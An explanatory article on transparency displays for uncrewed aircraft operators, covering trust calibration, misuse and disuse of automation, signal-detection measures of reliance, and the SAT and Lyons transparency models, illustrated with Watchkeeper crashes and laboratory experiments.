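# Transparency displays for calibrating operator trust in uncrewed aircraft

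## What a transparency display is and what it is meant to correct

A transparency display is the part of an operator's screen that shows what the software flying an uncrewed aircraft is about to do, the reasons for it, the software's confidence level and the predicted result. The operator supervises one or more of these aircraft from the ground and can accept, reject or change the software's plans. Designers add such displays to match the operator's trust to what the software can do, so that the operator accepts sound plans and rejects wrong ones.

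Researchers use several names for an aircraft's autonomy, the software that plans and flies. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, observed that authors use "automation" and "agent" interchangeably. Some authors distinguish automation from autonomous systems. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes automation as following programmed rules to a predefined result, while an autonomous system can learn from its surroundings, so nobody can predict its behaviour directly.

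### The operator's station

The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft works from the ground, either nearby or at a distance. When Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that the British Army formerly flew, first entered controlled civil airspace, its pilots sat in a control room at the airport, according to *Unmanned aircraft flies in UK civil airspace* by NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation safety, described a smaller operation in which the remote pilot sat some miles away at a PC-based ground control station. The pilot also does not need a stick and rudder. Watchkeeper's operators picked waypoints on a map and the aircraft flew itself towards them, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017).

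The operator's screen usually shows a map of the route, the aircraft's condition (height, speed, fuel or battery, and the state of the radio link), a list of alerts, and the autonomous software's plans. Van de Merwe and colleagues collected 17 experiments on transparency, just over half of them military, and found three typical roles for the operator: answering the software's proposals, supervising it while it works, or only monitoring it. Bhaskara describes supervision as a loop in which the person watches the software's actions, receives feedback and gives commands for what comes next. Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several aircraft this way, but each extra aircraft adds constraints and replanning that compete for the operator's attention.

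Suppose an operator has three aircraft searching a stretch of coast, and the autonomy software proposes taking the northern one off its search and sending it around a bank of cloud. The operator can accept the plan with one click, but judging it takes longer, because the operator would have to know whether the software has accounted for fuel, whether it predicts ice in the cloud, and how much sea will go unsearched.

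### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary used here comes mostly from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, and from an earlier paper by Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. A pilot who feels sure that the autopilot will hold altitude through cloud trusts it. Reliance is behavior, such as when the same pilot leaves the autopilot engaged and turns to the radio.

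Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See separated attitude from action with a scheme by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the software and still fly by hand because engaging it takes too long, while a busy operator may accept a plan without much trusting it. People who are sure of their own skill and doubtful of the system also lean towards manual control. A display could therefore change how operators feel about the autonomy without changing their decisions, which is one reason researchers measure the two separately.

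### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with good calibration on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", below it. They also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator who trusts a superb system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, or only to the system as a whole and over the long run.

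In February 2017, a Watchkeeper stalled and crashed after ice in the pitot head, the probe that senses airspeed, disrupted its flight controls, Janes reported. An operator with calibrated trust would leave such an aircraft to its route in dry air and watch it closely in freezing cloud. An operator who assumed it flew as well in ice as in sunshine would overtrust it, while one who stayed ready to take control throughout every flight, even in July, because of the crash would undertrust it.

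Poorly calibrated trust tends to lead to misuse or disuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley describe misuse as overreliance on automation, which can cause monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. For an operator who receives plans from the automation, misuse means accepting a wrong plan and disuse means rejecting a sound one.

Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, recounts experiments by Victor Riley, who let people choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. Only 35% of undergraduates used the aid in normal conditions, rising to 50% under high workload, but that share did not fall after the aid failed. Experienced people can also misuse automation. In a follow-on experiment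 with pilots, one third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

An example of disuse is the crash of another Watchkeeper at Aberporth in Wales on 13 June 2018. According to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, the aircraft landed beyond its touchdown point and veered right, and its computer failed to register that it was on the ground. Near the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing, powered up the engine and climbed away. At 40 feet the pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree. The Ministry of Defence concluded in its report that the engine cut was the cause of the accident, and that without any action by the crew the aircraft would have completed its go-around and could then have tried another approach.

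Surprise could explain the engine cut as well as distrust of the autonomy could, so the cut alone does not show that the pilot distrusted it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A pilot who does not know that a go-around is under way needs to see it on the screen, while one who knows but does not trust it needs a reason to.

Intervening can also be unsafe when an operator cannot foresee how the software will respond. In November 2015, at Boscombe Down in England, a crew engaged "master override" after their Watchkeeper had twice failed to land. The aircraft's own systems then drove it into the runway 35 degrees nose-down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), which cites the official accident report.

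Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the alarmed condition is. If a fault occurs in one flight out of a thousand, a detector that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights will sound about eleven times in a thousand flights, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Pilots who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but they will also ignore the real alarm. Disuse can begin above the level of the crew. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides from ASASI for air safety investigators, counts the long delay in introducing an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground as a case of human distrust.

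Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without considering the person who must work with the result. The operator then gets whatever duties the automation leaves over, and both misuse and disuse become more likely. A bad division of labour can therefore cause what looks like an operator's error.

### Two meanings of transparency

"Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature, which van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish as seeing through and seeing into. A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the first sense when the delay is so short and the feedback so good that its user seems to handle the distant object directly. Transparency displays for uncrewed aircraft are transparent in the second sense, which some authors prefer to call "apparent". They make the machine more visible by showing what it is doing,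 why, and what it will do next.

Definitions also differ over whether transparency means what the operator is aware of or what the display shows. Bhaskara treats it as the operator's awareness of the software's actions, decisions and intentions, and then describes a transparent system as one that communicates this information through an interface. It is safer to use the word for the information on the display, because an operator may not read the software's reasons even when they are on the screen, and defining transparency as awareness leaves no way to describe that failure.

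A transparency display differs from much of what a ground station already shows. Status data give the aircraft's present condition, such as its height, its battery voltage and whether the engine is running. In an accident at West Wales Airport that CHIRP reviewed in *The Swiss cheese strikes again*, the remote pilot saw that the engine had stopped, and the aircraft had lost all electrical power. Such information is vital, but it describes the aircraft's condition, not what any software is planning. An alarm draws attention to one condition when it crosses a threshold. In the coastal search, status data would give the northern aircraft's fuel, and an alarm would sound if the fuel ran low. A transparency display would show that the autonomy plans to go round the cloud because it predicts ice there, that the detour will leave the aircraft twenty minutes of reserve, and that the forecast used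 is three hours old.

The ASASI slides list training, displays and the automation itself as separate places to intervene. Training can teach operators in advance that the software handles ice badly, but they will not know whether a particular plan goes through ice unless something shows them at the time. Displays also depend on training, because a line on the screen about the age of a forecast means little to an operator who never learned why the planner makes mistakes with old forecasts.

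Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its makers built it). The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, the most common guide to what transparency displays should contain, draws on these among other sources.

### Autonomy that is nearly always right

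A transparency display has to correct two opposite errors, since operators can distrust the software when its plan is right and trust it when its plan is wrong. Bhaskara notes that operators often have trouble seeing why complex software has chosen a course of action, so they question it and trust it less. Making the software look more competent will reduce that distrust, but it will also make operators more willing to accept wrong plans. To improve calibration, the display has to help operators tell right plans from wrong ones, which is harder than raising or lowering trust.

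The more reliable the automation, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively when it fails, a problem Van de Merwe and colleagues call the automation conundrum. Experience does not correct this, because operators can review many plans from a highly reliable system without encountering an error. If a system is wrong in one plan out of ten, and the errors fall at random, almost every operator will encounter an error within fifty plans. If it is wrong in one out of a hundred, about 60% of operators will encounter none.

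Lee and See describe a loop in which people rely on automation, see it work, trust it more and monitor it less. Their trust can therefore keep growing despite occasional faults, because nobody catches them. Other duties make this worse. Lee and See cite experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people who had several tasks at once and highly reliable automation trusted the automation too much and missed its failures. In comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation, an airline check airman, a pilot who assesses other pilots, complained that most of those he flew with "do not back up the automation with raw data".

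A failure may leave operators very little time to react. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions* (2026) describes a Peregrine, a 200-kilogram drone helicopter, hovering in autonomous mode 60 feet above the Gulf of Oman at the end of a routine two-and-a-half-hour patrol. A computer error sent it towards the water. One of its operators noticed the descent "almost out of the corner of my eye", and they were able to save it a foot or two above the sea because they were already in position to land it by hand.

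A transparency display probably would not have helped there. A display changes what the operator knows at the moment of decision, but it does not make the autonomy more reliable. When a fault occurs without warning, there may be no plan to inspect and no time to inspect it. A display can also mislead when its data are bad. If ice blocks the airspeed probe, a display that draws on the same probe may give a coherent and therefore persuasive reason for a wrong action. The display is more likely to help when the operator has information that the software lacks. Bhaskara cites researcher Joseph Lyons's example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who can see that the robot uses the sensors, and who has heard that someone has compromised them, knows to take over.

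A display also takes time to read for every plan, and it can lead the operator to reject sound ones. If the autonomy is right 99 times in 100, an operator who accepts everything makes one error per hundred plans. If a display leads the operator to catch the one wrong plan but also to reject three sound ones, the number of errors rises from one to three. The display may still be worthwhile if the wrong plan would have destroyed an aircraft and each rejection only causes a few minutes' delay, but not if the rejections lead to the loss of the person the aircraft were searching for.

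Van de Merwe and colleagues hope that transparency can be a "free lunch" that eases the conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation, and they see an overall trend in its favour across their 17 experiments. However, Rajabiyazdi pooled the results of ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

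## Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

Whether a transparency display improves performance depends partly on how the experimenter measures performance. The simplest measure compares the share of plans the operator accepts with the share that are right. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used this comparison among others. In their first experiment, students used an aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid's turn advice was right 87.5% of the time, and the students followed it about 72% of the time. The researchers wanted to bring the rate at which students followed the advice closer to its accuracy.

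An operator's acceptance rate can match the autonomy's reliability even when the operator's decisions are poor. Suppose the autonomy is right in 75 plans out of 100, and an operator accepts 75 of the 100 at random. The two rates match, but the operator will accept about 19 of the 25 wrong plans and reject about 19 of the 75 sound ones, making more errors than if they had accepted every plan.

A better measure counts sound and wrong plans separately, which gives four possible outcomes.

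| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| Wrong plan | False acceptance (misuse) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of sound plans that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong plans that the operator rejects. The false acceptance rate, which statisticians usually call the false alarm rate, is one minus the correct rejection rate.

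A high hit rate alone does not show that reliance matches reliability, because an operator who accepts every plan without checking it has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of 0%. Overall accuracy is little better, because the same operator would be right 75% of the time with a system that is 75% reliable and 99% of the time with one that is 99% reliable.

Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment came close to this pattern. Students followed correct turn advice 72% of the time and wrong turn advice 68% of the time, so they barely distinguished the two. The 68% is a rough figure because each student saw only four wrong recommendations. In a second experiment, where each student saw eight wrong recommendations, students followed about 75% of the correct advice and 57% of the wrong advice.

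### Sensitivity and response bias

A display can make operators more suspicious without helping them tell sound plans from wrong ones. They then reject more wrong plans (correct rejections) but accept fewer sound ones (hits), and a display that makes them less suspicious can have the opposite effect. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell sound plans from wrong ones from the general readiness to accept plans.

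Signal detection theory assumes that each plan gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Sound plans make a better impression on average than flawed ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. In the standard version, each set forms a bell curve of the same width, and the operator accepts any plan whose impression exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

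d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(.16) is about −1.

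An operator who accepts 84% of sound plans and 16% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. One who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting plans. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.1 in the first ship experiment and 0.5 in the second.

### The vehicle selection task

A group at the University of Western Australia has used one laboratory task in a series of experiments on transparency. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe the task most fully in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a slightly different version in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

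On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats, and must choose the better one to send. Each vehicle has a score for each of three capabilities: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will burn. Lower scores are better. The screen also shows how much weight each capability carries for that mission. Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% make the choice easy because only one capability matters much. When the weights are 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant has to consider the capabilities in combination.

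Four environmental factors, such as thunderstorms, also appear on the map. A factor whose symbol lies on a vehicle's path raises or lowers one of that vehicle's scores by a stated amount. The participant has to ignore the others.

An automated aid, the Recommender, uses the same information to recommend one vehicle as Plan A, leaving the other as Plan B. It sometimes misses a relevant factor or miscalculates its effect. Suppose time carries 80% of the weight, an aircraft needs 30 minutes and a boat needs 42, and a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes. The boat is the right choice because it takes 42 minutes and the aircraft takes 44. If the aid misses the storm, or adds only 10 minutes for it, it will wrongly recommend the aircraft. If the boat needed only 35 minutes, adding 10 instead of 14 would still be an error, but the aid would correctly recommend the boat. The experimenters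 included some missions in which the aid made an error but still recommended the right vehicle, so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they spotted a mistake.

In the 2024 version, the low-transparency display showed how heavily the aid had weighted each capability. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid had rated higher on each capability, with bar graphs of its scores, the factors it had included and how much each had raised or lowered the score. Participants could spot a storm the aid had missed because its symbol was absent from the graph. They had 25 seconds to choose (60 in the 2023 version) and learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right.

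Gegoff and colleagues used stricter definitions than the ones above. Their participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, and a response counted as a hit only if they accepted a sound plan and judged the information correctly. The hit rate can therefore fall because participants misjudged the information, even if they accepted the sound plan. The researchers also counted a mission as unreliable whenever the information was wrong, even if the recommended vehicle was right, so an aid they described as "65% reliable" recommended the right vehicle in more than 65% of missions.

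One advantage of the task is that every plan has a known right answer, which operators in the field seldom get. The task also makes rejecting a plan unusually easy, because rejecting Plan A means choosing Plan B, and B is right whenever A is wrong. An operator who rejects a real route usually has to find another one, so the laboratory rates are probably better evidence of whether operators recognise a wrong plan than of what they would do next.

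### A worked example

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 200 missions each, half with each display. The students had an aid that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. The figures below come from the 64 students who did not see the aid's own confidence ratings. Showing those ratings made no overall difference to accuracy.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
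| Hit rate | .85 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 |
| False acceptance rate | .28 | .27 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| z(false acceptance rate) | −0.58 | −0.61 |
| d′ | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.36 |

For low transparency, d′ is 1.04 + 0.58 = 1.62, and c is minus half of 1.04 − 0.58, or −0.23. (The paper's table of averages over all participants prints the low and high hit rates the wrong way round, but its breakdown by group has them right.)

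The paper itself reports d′ values of 1.79 and 2.18 and c values of −.23 and −.40. It calculates the scores for each student and then averages them, which gives different results from using the average rates because z is nonlinear. For example, two students with hit rates of .99 and .71 have an average hit rate of .85, for which z is 1.04, but the average of their two z values is 1.44. Averaging individual scores is the better practice, but readers cannot calculate the published d′ from the published rates.

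Perfect scores also require a correction, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Tatasciore and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of plans of that type. With 75 sound plans and 25 wrong ones, a student who accepted every plan would get adjusted rates of .993 and .98, and so a d′ of about 0.4 instead of 0. The correction is reasonable, but it makes a person who showed no discrimination appear to have some, especially when wrong plans are few.

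The fuller display improved sensitivity, but students caught almost no more wrong plans with it. Disuse fell from about 11 sound plans rejected per 100 missions to about 7, while misuse stayed at about 7 wrong plans accepted. Students became better at telling sound plans from wrong ones but also readier to agree, and the two changes cancelled out for wrong plans. If c had stayed at −0.23 while d′ rose to 1.95, the hit rate would have been about .89 and the correct rejection rate about .77. With the fuller display, students accepted 75% of all plans, exactly the aid's reliability, so they would have appeared perfectly calibrated in a simple comparison of percentages.

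A negative c is not necessarily a fault. When most plans are sound, an operator should need less persuading to accept one. Under the theory's assumptions, the cut-off that costs least overall is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of wrong plans × cost of accepting one) ÷ (share of sound plans × cost of rejecting one)]

If d′ is 1.95, 75% of plans are sound and both errors are equally harmful, the best c is about −0.56, so the students were a little too reluctant to accept plans. If accepting a wrong plan is three times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the best c is 0. If it is ten times as harmful, the best c is about +0.6, and the students were much too willing to accept. Evaluators therefore have to decide how harmful each kind of error is before they can judge whether a display's effect on bias is good or bad.

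### Trust ratings and behaviour

Many experiments use questionnaires, which take much less work than counting decisions on plans with known answers. A typical questionnaire asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the Recommender" on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings measure an attitude that is only weakly linked to what people do.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, meaning using the automation or acting on its advice. They found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In a separate comparison of experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as dependence did. A designer who judged an improved system by trust ratings alone would therefore tend to overestimate how much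 more operators will use it.

Patton's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier version of the review. That version reports a weighted average correlation of .15 between trust and dependence, which means that differences in trust account for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a sample of six people. Pharmer and colleagues found a higher correlation, .45, in their first ship experiment, but this still leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained.

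Trained pilots show a similar gap. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators filled in a trust checklist after every trial, but their answers did not predict how long they left the automation on. When their workload was high, they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link between reported trust and reliance, but the result fits the larger review.

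Trust questionnaires are more useful for comparing the same person's ratings of two displays than for correlations across people, because one person's 3 may be another's 4. When Tatasciore and colleagues made this comparison, trust rose from 2.29 with the sparse display to 2.58 with the fuller one. Hits rose too, but correct rejections stayed flat. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong plans, which could not be inferred from the higher trust rating. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the fuller display raised the hit rate from .88 to .94 but did not change trust. Trust did differ with the aid's reliability, and was much higher for the more reliable aid (3.14 against 2.30).

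Ratings can also miss changes in the automation's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an experiment that varied an aid's reliability from block to block, people's performance tracked the changes but their trust ratings did not. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such self-assessments because the study had no measure of system performance, which a direct test of calibration requires.

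A questionnaire can help explain a result. For example, it can distinguish an operator who rejects sound plans out of distrust from one who finds the screen confusing, but it cannot show whether the operator accepted the right plans.

### The operator without the aid

Hit and correct rejection rates show how people respond to advice, but not whether the advice helped. Measuring that requires comparing their performance with how the same people do on the same task without the aid. Aided performance can be worse than unaided performance, as Metzger and Parasuraman found in a study cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. The same paper places this risk below a reliability of roughly 70–75%, a threshold from work by Wickens and Dixon. People working with automation can also be less accurate than the automation alone. Patton cites several experiments in which this happened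 because people rejected correct advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of accuracy with and without the aid. In 20 practice missions completed by hand before using the aid, students in the group from the worked example chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. With the aid, which was right 75% of the time, overall accuracy was about 82% with the sparse display and 86% or 87% with the fuller one, as estimated from the hit and correct rejection rates. The sparse display therefore seems not to have improved accuracy, although students decided about two seconds faster than they had by hand.

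The comparison also helps interpret the correct rejection rate of .73. If students could have chosen the right vehicle 84% of the time alone, and the missions on which the aid erred were no harder than the rest, then its wrong advice led them away from the right answer in about one such mission in ten. Without the unaided figure, a reader might credit the display for rejections that students could have made using only the map.

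These are only estimates. The unaided practice missions always came first, so any improvement with experience would make the aid seem more helpful than it was, and 20 missions give a noisy baseline. Gegoff and colleagues chose not to compare aided and unaided performance in their experiment for similar reasons. A proper test would give each operator enough unaided missions for a reliable baseline and vary whether those came before or after the aided ones.

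## Deciding what the display should say

The designer of a transparency display has to choose a few facts to show from the many that the autonomy has used. The usual guide is the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory technical report. They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand what the software intends, how it is performing, what it plans to do next and how it reasons.

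### The three levels

The model is based on a theory of situation awareness that Mica Endsley published in 1995. Endsley divided a person's knowledge of a changing situation into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might read a 26-knot crosswind, understand that it exceeds what the aircraft can handle, and foresee that a landing will not be possible.

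The SAT model applies the same three steps to what an operator needs to know about the software. Level 1 covers the software's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, such as fuel, terrain or vehicle limits. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are, since they depend on many things that nobody knows exactly.

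The SAT levels do not have to build on each other as Endsley's do, where a person cannot understand elements they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" and suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons.

They also do not expect transparency to raise trust. If a display reveals that the software is unreliable, operators should trust it less.

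### A cargo aircraft proposes to divert

Suppose that at 14:00 an uncrewed cargo aircraft is 30 minutes from its destination, Norfield, with fuel for 95 minutes. Its planning software predicts too much crosswind at Norfield and proposes landing at Easton, which is 40 minutes from both the aircraft and Norfield. The change needs a remote operator's approval. A display based on the SAT model could show these lines.

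| Level | Line on the display | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed: divert to Easton | Whether Easton can receive the aircraft and its cargo |
| 1 | Current course: Norfield. Awaiting approval | Whether the aircraft has already turned |
| 2 | Forecast crosswind at Norfield at 14:30: 26 knots. Limit: 20 knots | The forecast against another weather source, and the limit against the aircraft's manual |
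| 2 | Weston ruled out: runway closed | The closure against the airport's current notices |
| 3 | Arrival at Easton: 14:40, with 55 minutes of fuel left | The arithmetic, and the remaining fuel against the required reserve |
| 3 | If Norfield proves unusable on arrival: Easton at 15:10, with 25 minutes of fuel left. Required reserve: 30 minutes | Whether the decision can wait until the aircraft reaches Norfield |
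| 3 | Chance of crosswind above the limit at 14:30: 70% | Very little from a single flight |
| 3 | Forecast issued at 11:00 | Whether a newer report exists |

The Level 1 lines are enough for an operator to catch an obviously wrong plan, such as a diversion to an airport that cannot unload the cargo. The Level 2 lines help an operator who knows something about the plan's assumptions, such as that Weston's runway reopened at noon. The Level 3 fuel figures show how much fuel each choice would use.

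The 70% estimate is much harder to check. If the wind turns out to be within the limit, the estimate may still have been good, because it allowed a 30% chance of that. An operator would need records of many similar forecasts to see whether the wind exceeded the limit about 70% of the time.

Some of these lines would work better as graphics. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control station that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. They also cite a design that uses blocks to represent the fuel each plan needs. Any block that would take the aircraft below its refuelling line turns red. On that display, continuing to Norfield and diverting from there would show red.

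### Letting the operator correct the plan

The 2014 model describes information going only from the software to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) extended it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, arguing that information needs to go both ways when the software can use human input. In their example, the software shows the three constraints it planned around, and an operator with access to intelligence reports tells it to ignore one. If the software didn't show its constraints, the operator might not realise that an unimportant one had made the plan worse.

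In the diversion, the operator could tell the planner that Weston has reopened, and the planner would then produce a new proposal with new reasons and predictions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe these links as loops: a change of plan changes which constraints matter and what outcomes to expect, and a failed prediction makes the software replan. They still call the three levels independent, which makes sense for the contents of a display. However, the levels depend on one another in the software's calculations, so a display that updated the proposed route but kept the old fuel estimate would mislead the operator.

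The software also needs information about the operator's goals. If the cargo includes blood that a hospital in Norfield needs by 16:00, landing at Easton may defeat the purpose of the flight. A planner without that deadline would treat the diversion as a small delay.

Two-way transparency therefore needs controls as well as a display. In 2018 it was still largely a proposal. IMPACT, a military planning system that manages several uncrewed vehicles, already let operators revise the constraints and ask for more of the rationale, but the researchers had not yet tested in their own experiments how two-way communication affected performance.

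Such controls also give operators a new way to make a plan worse. If Weston is still closed, an operator who removes the constraint turns a sound plan into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues listed a related outcome in 2014, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong plan but makes the wrong adjustment. The usual scoring would count this as a correct rejection. An evaluator who lets operators edit plans therefore has to score the plan the aircraft flies.

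### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See's three bases of trust (purpose, process and performance) divide the information differently. For purpose, the operator of the cargo aircraft might need to know that the planner was designed to keep landings within safety limits, not to protect delivery times. For process, the operator would learn that the planner compares a forecast crosswind with a fixed limit. For performance, the operator would learn how often the planner's earlier weather diversions proved necessary.

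Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator. Chen and colleagues took up this proposal but changed the meaning of purpose. In their Level 1, purpose is the software's current goal, such as reaching Easton, whereas Lee and See meant the designers' intention. The current goal belongs on the screen because it changes during a flight, while the designers' intention stays the same and can be learned in training.

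Past performance is probably the most useful of the three for calibration, if the record fits the situation. An operator who reads "right in 95% of diversions" would be encouraged to accept this one, while an operator who reads "right in 60% of diversions based on forecasts more than two hours old" would have good reason to look for a newer forecast first. The SAT model includes past performance but doesn't single it out in any of its three levels.

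### Lyons's model

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, covers more ground than the SAT model. He was then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and he wrote about robots in general, including uncrewed aircraft. He divides what a robot should convey about itself into four "models", or areas of understanding:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad principles by which it deals with people, including whether it can override a human command.
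- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions and what data it uses.
- The environment model covers its understanding of terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits.

He adds two areas in which the robot shows how it models the people it works with. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue.

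Much of this overlaps with the SAT levels. The proposed landing at Easton belongs to the task model, and the comparison of crosswind with the limit belongs to the analytical model. The teamwork model adds a line that a designer working from the SAT levels could easily leave out: "Without a reply by 14:05, the aircraft will divert." An operator who does not know this may think ignoring the proposal keeps the aircraft on course for Norfield.

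Lyons also gives an example that links reliability to circumstances more directly. A search robot warns its operator that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains, so the operator can send a human search party instead. Similarly, the cargo aircraft's display could warn that the planner's wind predictions are poor near the hills around Norfield.

Some of this information can be left to training, which Lyons names as the other place to provide transparency and considers especially useful for the intentional and analytical models. He warns that experiments in which novices use a robot briefly may be misleading, because people who understand the robot well may rely on it differently.

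### Problems with the levels

The word "level" suggests that a Level 3 display is more transparent than a Level 1 display. Experimenters have often used it that way, adding each level to the one before, so operators who see predicted outcomes also see more information in total. If their decisions get better or worse, the cause could be either the predictions or the amount of information.

The same difficulty arises outside aviation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The four levels of transparency differed in both the amount and the type of information. To separate these effects, an experimenter could compare a display of Levels 1 and 2 with an equally long display of Levels 1 and 3.

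Researchers have also put different information in the levels. Bhaskara compared five sets of experiments led by Mercado, Stowers, Selkowitz and Wright, only some of which used the SAT model to define their displays. The table shows what each display contained at first and what the experimenters then added.

| Experiment | Sparsest display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
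| Mercado (2016) | Plan | Reasons | Uncertainty | None |
| Stowers (2016) | Plan and reasons | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty | None |
| Selkowitz (2016) | Status and location | Reasons | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Wright (2015) | Routes coloured by the time or energy they need | Reasons | Effect on total resources | None |
| Wright (2016) | Notice of a recommended route change | Reason for the change | Age of the report behind it | None |

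"High transparency" could therefore mean a prediction, a statement of uncertainty or the age of a report. The sparsest displays also differed. In Wright's 2015 experiment, the coloured routes showed how much time or energy each route would take, which is a kind of prediction. In a later experiment with Selkowitz's robot, a robotic mule that carries supplies for infantry, the Level 1 display included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which sounds like Level 2.

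Part of the confusion comes from the original report. Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. Weather appears at all three levels, with weather reports as part of the system's status at Level 1, environmental constraints at Level 2, and an outdated weather report as an example of a limitation at Level 3. In a 2016 experiment, Wright treated the age of a report as additional reasoning. Two designers could follow the model carefully and still put the 11:00 forecast under different levels, or both could leave it out because each assumed it belonged to a level they had decided not to show.

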